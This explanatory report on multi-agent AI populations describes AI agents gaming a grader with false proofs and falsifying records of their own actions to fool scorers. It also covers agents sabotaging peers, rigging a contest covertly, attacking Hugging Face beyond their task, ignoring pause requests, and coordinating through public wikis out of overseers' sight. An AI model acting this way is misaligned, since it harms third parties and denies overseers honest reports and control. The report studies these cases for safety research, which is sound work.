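To study how a large group of agents collaborates, Google DeepMind had 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro try to solve 71 mathematical problems, as Clark describes in *Import AI 472*. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. They were told in the system prompt to produce genuine proofs, and warned that the organisers would detect any attempt to get around verification and reject it without credit.

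The agents solved 37 problems correctly in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader, and over the next 27 minutes the swarm exploited it to get the remaining 34 marked as solved.

The library was the main reason the exploit spread so fast. Whenever the grader accepted a solution, the system published it there for all the agents to study. This had been a sensible way to share good techniques, but it now presented false proofs as successful examples. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) reports that other agents worked out the method from these examples and added it to their own notes. Agents later shared it in private messages too.

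This process resembles selection. In the simulated market for arithmetic answers, profitable prompts spread even when they made the answers worse. In the swarm, proofs that the grader accepted spread whether or not they proved anything.

The researchers classified the agents by their behavior. Nine agents used the flaw without much hesitation, and another five did so after first refusing. Twenty-four refused to cheat and objected. The other 62 never noticed the flaw, because the problems ran out while they were still working on real proofs.

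The five agents that switched to cheating gave reasons that make sense in a competition. They had seen false proofs enter the library without penalty, and one concluded that the warning in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff". Each problem also went permanently to whoever submitted a solution first, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then lose the problem to a cheat who had put in a fraction of the effort. Waiting put an agent at a greater disadvantage as fewer problems remained.

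The objectors responded in many ways. One examined the library, warned other agents privately and stopped working in protest. Another confirmed that the flaw was real, declined to use it and posted a public warning. Several proposed repairs. One, which had also guessed that the run was an alignment test, demanded that the organisers cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems.

None of this stopped the cheating. The objectors sent their complaints to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run, and they could not remove a false proof, dispute a claim or penalise another agent. They outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14 but had no procedure for acting on their majority. The towns in Emergence World had such a procedure, but the Gemini agents there still committed hundreds of violations.

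The false proofs were deceptive by the functional definition, because the grader treated them like real ones and their senders received credit. It is less clear whether the cheats colluded. They shared a method, and its spread defeated the purpose of the system. But they were also competing for a limited number of problems, and most of the sharing happened automatically through the library, so the cheating is better described as contagion than as conspiracy. This matters for prevention because a monitor that looks for secret agreements might find very little here.

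According to The Next Web, cutting off communication would have stopped the agents from catching cheats without preventing the cheating. It is right about catching cheats, since the objectors found the false proofs in the same library. The first agent would still have cheated, because it found the flaw alone, but without the library probably fewer of the others would have found it in 27 minutes. A better option might be to keep the library but publish each proof only after a second, different check has approved it.

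The cheating stayed inside the experiment, unlike in the Hugging Face incident. That incident began with a swarm of agents cheating on a cyber test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

### Three agents with incompatible orders

The swarm's agents competed for the same credit, but one agent's honest proof did not undo another's. Anthropic tested what happens when agents cannot all succeed, basing the test on something it had seen in real use. It gave three copies of the same model access to one piece of software and told each to convert it to a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

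Without being prompted to, every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended. Either one agent shut the others out (settlement by force), all but one gave up (settlement by passivity), or all three agreed to a truce. Some conflicts had not ended when time ran out.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, whereas 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, agents apologised, undid the damage and asked a human to decide. However, some truces between Mythos agents came only after one agent had won by force and then restored the others' access. A company that looked only at the final state would miss the period when two of its agents could not work.

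A truce among agents may also fail the users who instructed them. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages and let the winner keep the software. One agent chose measures that looked neutral but were likely to favour its own language, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. The solution was peaceful and perhaps reasonable, but two of the three users had not agreed to it. A researcher who counted every truce as a success would also miss the small deception.

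### Why the percentages are not rates

A single run can show that something is possible. The DeepMind swarm shows that a warning in the prompt does not reliably prevent cheating, and the Claude town shows that agents can be dishonest without committing crimes. Researchers can also use detailed logs to trace how a behaviour spread, which they cannot do from a final score. These findings help people design safeguards, which have to deal with possible failures as well as common ones.

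A rate requires many reasonably independent cases in which the agents had the same opportunity. The statement that 14% of the swarm cheated meets neither condition. The 62 agents that never noticed the flaw did not decide against using it. Among the 38 that knew about it, 14 (37%) cheated. With 700 problems instead of 71, many more agents would have had time to notice the flaw, and the overall share might have been much higher. It could also have been lower if an objector had been able to remove the first false proofs.

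The 38 agents also did not decide independently. The converts cheated because others had done so without punishment. If the first few agents had behaved differently, many later decisions could have changed. For statistical purposes, a swarm of 100 agents that watch each other is closer to one observation than to 100. The Next Web reports that the same pattern appeared in independent runs, so the cheating was not a one-off. But to estimate how often a swarm like this goes wrong, researchers would have to count runs, not agents.

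The same applies to the mixed town, where two of the ten agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the violations. A rerun in which they got on well with their neighbours might produce a very different total. Anthropic's 98% is the closest to a true rate in this group of studies because it comes from 120 separate episodes, and chance alone would probably move it by only a few percentage points. But it covers only three copies of one model in a single dispute over one piece of software.

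The same caution applies to runs without a failure. If a failure occurs in half of all runs, a single run has an even chance of missing it. Even 20 independent runs without a failure would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 14%. Twenty runs is already a lot for a simulation that takes 15 days, and a company running thousands of such groups would want to rule out much rarer failures.

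## How the number and similarity of agents change the outcome

Repeating a simulation of 100 agents doesn't show what 10 or 10,000 would do. Only a few studies have varied the number of agents while keeping everything else the same. The agents' similarity is a separate influence, because adding a copy of an existing agent may have a different effect from adding an independent one. Most simulations vary at most one of number and similarity. For example, the mixed town in Emergence World combined different models but still had ten agents.

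### From two agents to a million

The most thorough study of population size, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), uses a simple word game. Each round paired two agents at random, and each agent chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent could see its last five rounds. It was told to maximise its own points, but not that it belonged to a population.

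An agent that chooses between two words and remembers at most five rounds can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers fed each history to the model, recorded how likely the model was to produce each word next, and stored the probabilities in a table. A simulated agent looks up its history and draws a word using the stored probabilities. This takes so little computation that the team could run populations of up to a million, according to Quadir, who wrote the announcement for City St George's, University of London. In the 2025 preprint of the study, the researchers checked the table for one model and word pair by comparing it with 1,000 answers from the model itself for each of 64 histories. They found significant differences for four histories, while chance alone would produce about three.

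The experiments tested 11 pairs of socially loaded words on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, all now several generations old. Every agent in a population ran on the same model. The number of meetings grew in proportion to the population, so agents in large populations had as much experience as those in small ones.

Flint and colleagues compared the word a lone agent preferred before its first meeting with the word the population settled on. Interaction sometimes amplified an existing preference and sometimes created one. GPT-4o agents had almost no preference between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African". Interaction could also reverse a preference, as with Llama agents, which individually preferred "straight" to "gay" but tended to settle on "gay" in populations of six or more. Lone agents on all four models had nearly the same preferences between "her"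 and "his", but QwQ and Phi populations converged on "her" and the other two models' populations on "his".

Larger populations were more predictable. GPT-4o populations settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000.

A majority vote is a rough analogy. If each voter independently has a 55% chance of choosing option A, the probability that A wins a majority is about 84% with 101 voters and over 99% with 1,001. Each voter's lean stays the same, but chance has less influence on the result in a larger group.

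The voting analogy explains only amplification. Voters with no lean would be equally likely to elect either option at any group size, and a larger electorate would make a reversal less likely. In the naming game, agents with no initial lean can still come to favor one word as a group, and a larger group can make a reversal more likely, because each agent's choice depends on what it remembers. An agent might choose evenly in its first round but, after a mismatch, return to one word slightly more readily than to the other. Testing a single agent with an empty memory cannot detect this tendency, but the many mismatches in a large population give it many chances to affect the outcome.

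### Why large populations always settle on the same word

Flint and colleagues explain this predictability with a mean-field theory, which treats the population as infinitely large so that chance averages out. Let x_k be the share of agents with history k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with history i ends up with history k after meeting an agent with history j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j).

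The first term removes agents whose history was k and has just changed, and the second adds agents whose history has just become k. Every agent starts with an empty memory and the equation contains no randomness, so an infinite population always follows the same path.

The population usually ends up with every agent remembering only one word. The researchers checked whether such a consensus is stable by calculating what happens if a few agents deviate from it. For most combinations of model and word pair, consensus was stable on one or both words. When both are stable, the population's starting point determines which one it reaches.

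Chance can push a finite population off this path. Two random matches may decide the outcome among three agents, but among 1,000, many agents would have to drift the same way. Above a critical population size, the agents settled on the same word in every run that reached a consensus. That size was 2 for Llama with the words "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". A test with 100 agents could therefore be large enough for one model and word pair but far too small for another.

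More agents don't always produce more agreement. Large Llama populations often failed to settle on either "less" or "more" because, according to the theory, neither consensus is stable. Flint and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents that could see the whole population's choices stopped reaching agreement above a certain population size.

The study measured bias in a convention, not collusion or deception. According to Quadir, Flint expects that group size could also affect collusion, deception and cooperation. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the naming game doesn't show in which direction. All its players gain by agreeing, whereas a cartel member gains by undercutting the others, and the temptation to do so usually grows with the number of members.

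### Selfishness in small and large groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied the effect of group size in three games where agents have a reason to defect. In the public goods game, each agent keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally. In the collective-risk dilemma, everyone receives a benefit only if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, agents harvest a shared resource that grows back. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and agents saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones.

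Willis and colleagues asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. The code could run without further calls to the model, which made it practical to simulate groups of up to 256 agents. Because the researchers told the models whether each strategy should be selfish or collective, the experiment can show whether selfishness is advantageous and spreads, but not whether agents would adopt it unprompted.

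The same instruction produced different strategies from different models. In the public goods game, groups using only Gemini's selfish strategies still did fairly well because those strategies often cooperated, while groups using only GPT's selfish strategies earned almost the lowest possible total. Collective strategies did not always do well either. With the shared resource, groups of 64 using only Gemini's collective strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare.

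To find out which strategies spread, the researchers simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. The users' agents played in random groups of 4 or 64, and users tended to copy others who had earned more, following the Fermi rule. The table shows averages from the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
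|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some consist entirely of collective agents, which then do very well. If half of all users are collective, this happens in about one in 16 groups of four but almost never in groups of 64. Such lucky groupings should matter less when agents play more games before anyone copies them, but raising the number of games from 4 to 16 hardly changed the results. Reciprocity may matter more, because many strategies respond to how many others cooperate, and an agent makes up a third of each other player's opponents in a group of four but only one of 63 in a group of 64.

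The temptation to defect was also stronger in larger groups. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back 2/n of each unit it gives, which is 0.50 in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64, so its net loss per unit nearly doubles. Many real resources work this way, including the researchers' example of an online service that slows down if too many assistants use it heavily. But the fall in welfare is therefore not purely an effect of the number of agents. Martínez-Martínez and Normann avoided this problem in their experiments with people by adjusting the payoffs for each group size.

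*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) seems to point the other way. The researchers kept the group at six players and varied the size of the population the players came from. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute up to 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of 120, all the players could lose their savings. The researchers measured what five models earned in groups that mixed two models at a time, then calculated which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. They did not tell any model to be selfish.

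In a population of six, which formed a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least compared with its partners. Within a group, whoever contributes less keeps more, whether or not the group reaches its target. When the risk of losing everything was 90%, groups reached the target 47% of the time after this selection, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. The switch happened at a population of seven or eight. A larger population lets agents copy members of other, more successful groups, which probably helps explain the change. The result did not hold under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models.

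The two studies are compatible because they varied the number of agents in different ways. In one, selfishness spread when more agents shared a single dilemma. In the other, fair sharing spread when there were more agents outside the group to meet and copy. A deployment of a million agents could resemble either case, depending on how many of them rely on the same resource.

Groups can also fail when no agent is selfish. *Avalon-M1*, a November 2026 study of agents trained on collective rewards, describes two runs that ended in catastrophe after a lottery had chosen who should act. The chosen agents deferred to the group, the group deferred back to them, and nobody acted.

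### Copies that make the same choice

Agents that run on the same model may act alike even when they have nothing to gain from it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents came online at the same time to build a game together, and 18 of them each created a branch of the shared code named "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. In another experiment, agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity flooded it with automated requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

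The branch name is the clearest evidence of similarity, since nothing rewarded that choice. Shared incentives could explain the other two results. Even unrelated agents have a reason to send more requests when capacity is scarce, and they would also tend to defect together in a round they knew was the last. Incentives made agents more alike in one task in *CollabSim* (2026), where larger groups showed more agreement because their members all turned to private investment to avoid being exploited by the others.

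In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents gave the same answer with and without incentives. They asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching a partner, and others for differing. All 16 models matched their own copies more often than people matched each other, even without an incentive. When matching was rewarded, copies gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When differing was rewarded, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

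Choosing at random would have worked well in the second task, since two agents that each pick a random letter of the alphabet match on average only once in 26 tries. In their reasoning, the models often wrote that they should choose something obscure, but copies of the same model still gave the same answer too often. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did, whether the task rewarded matching or differing.

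Similarity also limits how much individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose each agent's action has variance σ² and any two agents' actions have correlation ρ. The variance of the average action of N agents is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

If the agents are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. If ρ is 0.2, the variance never falls below a fifth of its original size, so averaging 1,000 agents reduces it no more than averaging five independent ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a shared component of this kind in simulated financial markets. But shared mistakes may not last. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a simulated freight market and attributes the agents' initial consensus to their common models, but its persistence to the market's institutions.

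### Whether copies could hold a large cartel together

Under the 1 − 1/n condition, larger cartels need more patient members. Each member is also less certain what the others will do. If eight rivals each decide independently and have even odds of cooperating, all eight cooperate only once in 256 times, while eight copies that always choose alike would all cooperate half the time. Similarity could therefore remove this uncertainty, which is one of the main obstacles to a large cartel.

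A seller whose rivals are copies of itself would still be tempted to undercut them, because if it treats their prices as given, it gains by charging slightly less. It would hold back only if it took into account that the copies would probably make the same decision. Similarity can also make a cartel collapse all at once, as when the agents in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma defected together.

Copies of a model don't always predict each other well either. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested this with a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and its partner has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first agent can give up 5 points to reveal the animal, or switch on a light at no loss, but the two have never agreed on what the light means. GPT-5.2 initially revealed the animal about 75% of the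 time. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it revealed the animal only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing from the light. Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with its own copies because it consistently used the light to mean "cat". In the experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, telling models that they faced a copy made little difference on average.

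The most direct evidence comes from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, which increased the number of identical sellers from two to five. The sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, could see each other's past prices, and were told to value long-run profit. Each market size had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Average rounds before stable collusion |
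|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | 3% | Never reached |

The five-seller cartel failed even though all the sellers ran on the same model. Impatience is an unlikely reason, because the sellers' discount factor was 0.95, and five sellers of identical products would need only 0.80 to sustain collusion. That threshold is only a rough guide here, since the products in this market differed. The five sellers' written reasoning showed more concern about being undercut, which suggests that they were uncertain about what the others would do despite being copies.

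The study tested differences only between pairs of sellers, so it does not show whether five different models would have done even worse at colluding. In the pairs, the kind of difference mattered. A language model and a Q-learning algorithm never reached stable collusion. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family did, and although they took more than twice as long as two identical sellers, their prices ended up almost as high. Anthropic's markets with up to eight sellers do not answer the question either, because the company did not report how high the matched prices were.

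A better test would vary number and similarity together. Researchers could run markets with 2, 5, 20 and 100 sellers, some made up of copies of one model with the same prompt, some of copies with different prompts and histories, and some of different models. They would need to adjust the payoffs so that undercutting was equally tempting at every size. If prices fell as quickly among copies as among different models, similarity would not help large cartels survive. If copies kept prices high at market sizes where different models competed, the prediction that large cartels are fragile would need revising for populations of copies.

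Forcing one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, would help show whether the copies were deterring each other or keeping prices high for another reason.

The test should also vary whether sellers know which model their rivals run on. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from several model families into cooperative games. When agents could see each other's model family, they split into groups by family, although the task didn't reward this. If sellers in a mixed market split in a similar way, copies of one model might form a cartel while sellers on other models continued to compete.

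## What has been observed in real agent populations

Some populations of interacting agents exist outside the laboratory, and researchers can compare their records with the simulations. Nobody set these populations up as experiments, so researchers have to work out afterwards which participants were agents, what influenced their behavior, and what would have happened without the other agents.

### Pricing software at petrol stations

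Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers kept prices high by responding to each other's price cuts. Researchers need to see every price to look for the same pattern in a real market. German petrol stations provide this data because they have had to report each price change to a public agency in real time since 2013. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017, according to trade publications.

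The economists did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. They tracked three measures for each station: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to a rival's change. For each measure, they found the week with the clearest break. Because a single break could have many causes, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them appearing to adopt in mid-2017.

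Adopters might differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit, such as having better managers. To deal with this, the economists predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Support from headquarters makes adoption cheaper but should have little to do with a local manager's skill.

Adopting the software raised stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 9% on average. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In markets with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose by about 38% if both did. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too, so these results are good evidence that it weakened competition.

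Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. Assad and colleagues link this delay to the long training that Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed, but the comparison is loose. A station that changed its price 20 times a day would make 7,300 changes in a year, while the simulated sellers needed at least 400,000 periods. Real software first trains on past market data, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) by Clark and Ershov, two of Assad's coauthors, so it may need less time. Because of the delay, the data contain only about six months of higher margins for stations that adopted in mid-2017.

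When both stations had adopted, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to answer a price rise. Response speed was one of the signs used to identify adoption, which partly explains the faster response. It doesn't explain why stations responded faster only to cuts, a pattern that fits a strategy of making undercutting unprofitable. A fixed rule to match any lower price would have much the same effect without any learning.

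The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In 2020, Assad and colleagues first estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 28%. For the final version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), they used four signs of adoption, including how prices responded to changes in the weather and the oil price. According to Clark and Ershov, this lowered the estimated share of adopters to about 20% and raised the estimated average increase in margins to about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. The final version also confirmed that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

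The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows which software each station used. Rivals with separate programs may have learned to avoid price wars, as the simulated sellers did, while those with the same program may have been coordinating through their supplier, which could combine their data. Plaintiffs in a California lawsuit allege the latter, claiming that petrol stations handed their pricing to a common algorithm with access to confidential information, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*.

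Slow coordination can also have other causes. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol retailers that signalled to each other through prices on a shared platform. After three years of bargaining and several price wars, they settled on a stable arrangement that increased their profits. A long delay before margins rise is therefore weak evidence that software was learning to collude.

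*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025), a newer study, uses better data on adoption, showing which algorithm each Swedish station used, and when, from 2021 to 2023. Only a handful used AI. These stations changed prices much more often than before, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Many more stations used software that follows fixed rules. In markets with two stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did.

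The Swedish margins are consistent with the German ones. Few Swedish stations used AI, so most of those stations' rivals presumably did not, and German margins did not rise in that situation either. But the Swedish study raises a doubt about the German method. If rule-based software also speeds up responses, some of the German "adopters" may have installed that instead of a program that learns.

People can also interfere with their software. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. In one version, prices were higher at first but declined in later games because participants overrode the algorithm or undercut rivals that relied on it. Simulations in which every seller always follows its algorithm omit this behavior. Such interference may matter less at German petrol stations, since the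 software's suppliers say that a large majority of adopters let it run without intervention.

### The Hugging Face incident

The petrol stations' software could only set prices. In July 2026, much more capable agents organised themselves during a test at OpenAI. The test, ExploitGym, sets hacking tasks in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

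*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. The three investigators worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

One agent, stuck on its task, discovered it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Over five days, about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to communicate or attack anyone. This was collusion in the sense used here, because the agents coordinated at the expense of a third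 party and the purpose of the test.

Recruitment began when the agent that had started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the second agent.

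The agents split the work into specialised "lanes", often with a coordinator for each. They also developed rules, such as announcing a risky step and waiting for vetoes. One agent asked whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the idea after another vetoed it as social engineering. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes agents that blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause.

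Some conventions spread by imitation. The first agent to create a personal mailbox never received a message in it. Another agent had the same idea five hours later, apparently independently, and others adopted it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who they were, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

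### Why agents helped each other

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task but might show the others how the scoring worked. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. When one volunteer hesitated, its recruiter argued that the volunteer's score was already lost, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that the volunteer should keep its promise. The volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

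The volunteers often had little to lose, because many were about to run out of budget or believed they had already disqualified themselves. The agent that invented one of these experiments cancelled its own attempt after deciding the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Another agent still had a very large budget but agreed to end its run early, reasoning that its chances of passing were probably close to zero.

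Unlike the members of a cartel, the agents on the board had no reason to undercut each other, because one agent's success did not lower another's score. They could still have left the demanding work to others, but Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of this.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model, so they may have cooperated because copies of one model do so more readily than different agents do. Training could also explain it. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents, and it believes that unauthorised communication began when this habit spread to tasks meant for one agent. Severe forms of this communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. The agents were incentivised to pass their tests and were not instructed to collude, but they already had some practice in collaborating when they came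 to the message board.

Wijk and colleagues also used a language model to classify why 100 agents had joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals, allowing several reasons per agent.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
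| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most agents therefore seem to have joined because they expected something useful for their own task, and fewer mentioned helping others. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced it.

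Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Some wrote that they had no way to report the problem, whereas the objectors in Google DeepMind's swarm had a feedback channel.

### Misleading a scorer that was not checking

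Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. After reading the paper describing the test, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they did not simply submit them. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to make a false solution look genuine. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of the agents' own actions. The falsified records all appeared to be small trials.

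These agents mostly aimed to deceive an automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak evidence that agents reasoned about hiding from people, but acknowledged their search could have missed stronger cases. However, some agents made harmful submissions to Hugging Face with innocent-looking descriptions that could have misled a human reader.

The agents were wrong about how they were being scored. OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had, and the attack could not improve their scores. A simulation designer who looked only at the real payoffs would have found no reason for the attack, so to predict behaviour, researchers also need to know what agents think they are rewarded for.

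### Why the figures are not general rates

Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90% joined the attack. This figure can't be generalized to all agents because, as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, but most of the others never had the chance to join.

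Many of the agents turned to the board because their tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if nobody could break into the program through the specified flaw. The test's developers did not intend any task to be impossible, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are affected. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and they had no safe way to end a task.

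Anderson also notes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems for these tests and used models less likely to refuse hacking requests. Reduced refusals help explain why agents were willing to attack Hugging Face, but they explain less about why agents shared notes and organised themselves. Monitoring might have stopped the group early, so the incident is a poor guide to how far such groups would get with monitoring in place.

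We also don't know how much the message board influenced the agents' behavior. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could work. Peers may have influenced the agents, but the breakthrough also made the attack look more useful to each agent individually. OpenAI could separate these effects by repeating the test in a secure environment, with and without a message board, and with both solvable and impossible tasks.

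The message counts are more reliable than the account of motives. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and that model had also run about 5% of the agents involved. They caught it making errors and could not rule out others. OpenAI also set the period they could investigate, which left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May.

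### Public wikis and shared code

In a separate incident, agents worked together without having been given impossible hacking tasks. On 4 September 2026, four researchers reported in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they had found about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were answering series of questions by looking up information online. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for each later one, so they pooled answers and asked each other for help.

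The first posts on the wiki date from 24 May, and activity surged on 16 June. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week and warned each other that a moderator was deleting their pages. The posts stopped almost completely on 22 June, the day after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI began. The researchers think that OpenAI intervened, and that these agents were probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

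Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the case shows such coordination can arise from an entirely harmless task. This is persuasive for communication, since agents will share answers without a hacking task if time is short and sharing helps. The incident is weaker evidence about whether they would also attack another company, and only the posts are public, not the reasoning behind them. The researchers could not tell whether the agents were in training or in a test.

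*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported similar activity on 12 more websites. The known cases are the ones that left public traces or that a company chose to describe. It is hard to estimate from them how common such groups are, because nobody has published how many comparable runs had no such contact.

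Models from another company have also coordinated when they were supposed to be working separately. Anderson describes an August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During the institute's cybersecurity tests, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories, and used accounts that other agents had created. This suggests that the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's training. However, Anderson considers this case less serious. He also thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to work together in a similar way, so the behaviour may have the same cause at both companies.

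### Moltbook and its human operators

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and had more than 150,000 registered agents within three days. Agents seemed to found a religion, publish manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. People ran the accounts, so the posts don't show that the agents did this unprompted, which would have been the largest demonstration so far of unplanned behaviour in an agent society. A security company found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and a flaw allowed people to post as any agent.

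Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to separate agents acting on their own from those with a person behind them. The software that most agents used wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which makes the gaps between its posts less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

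coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap.

Li measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. More than 80% of the 55,932 agents in the data had posted too little to classify.

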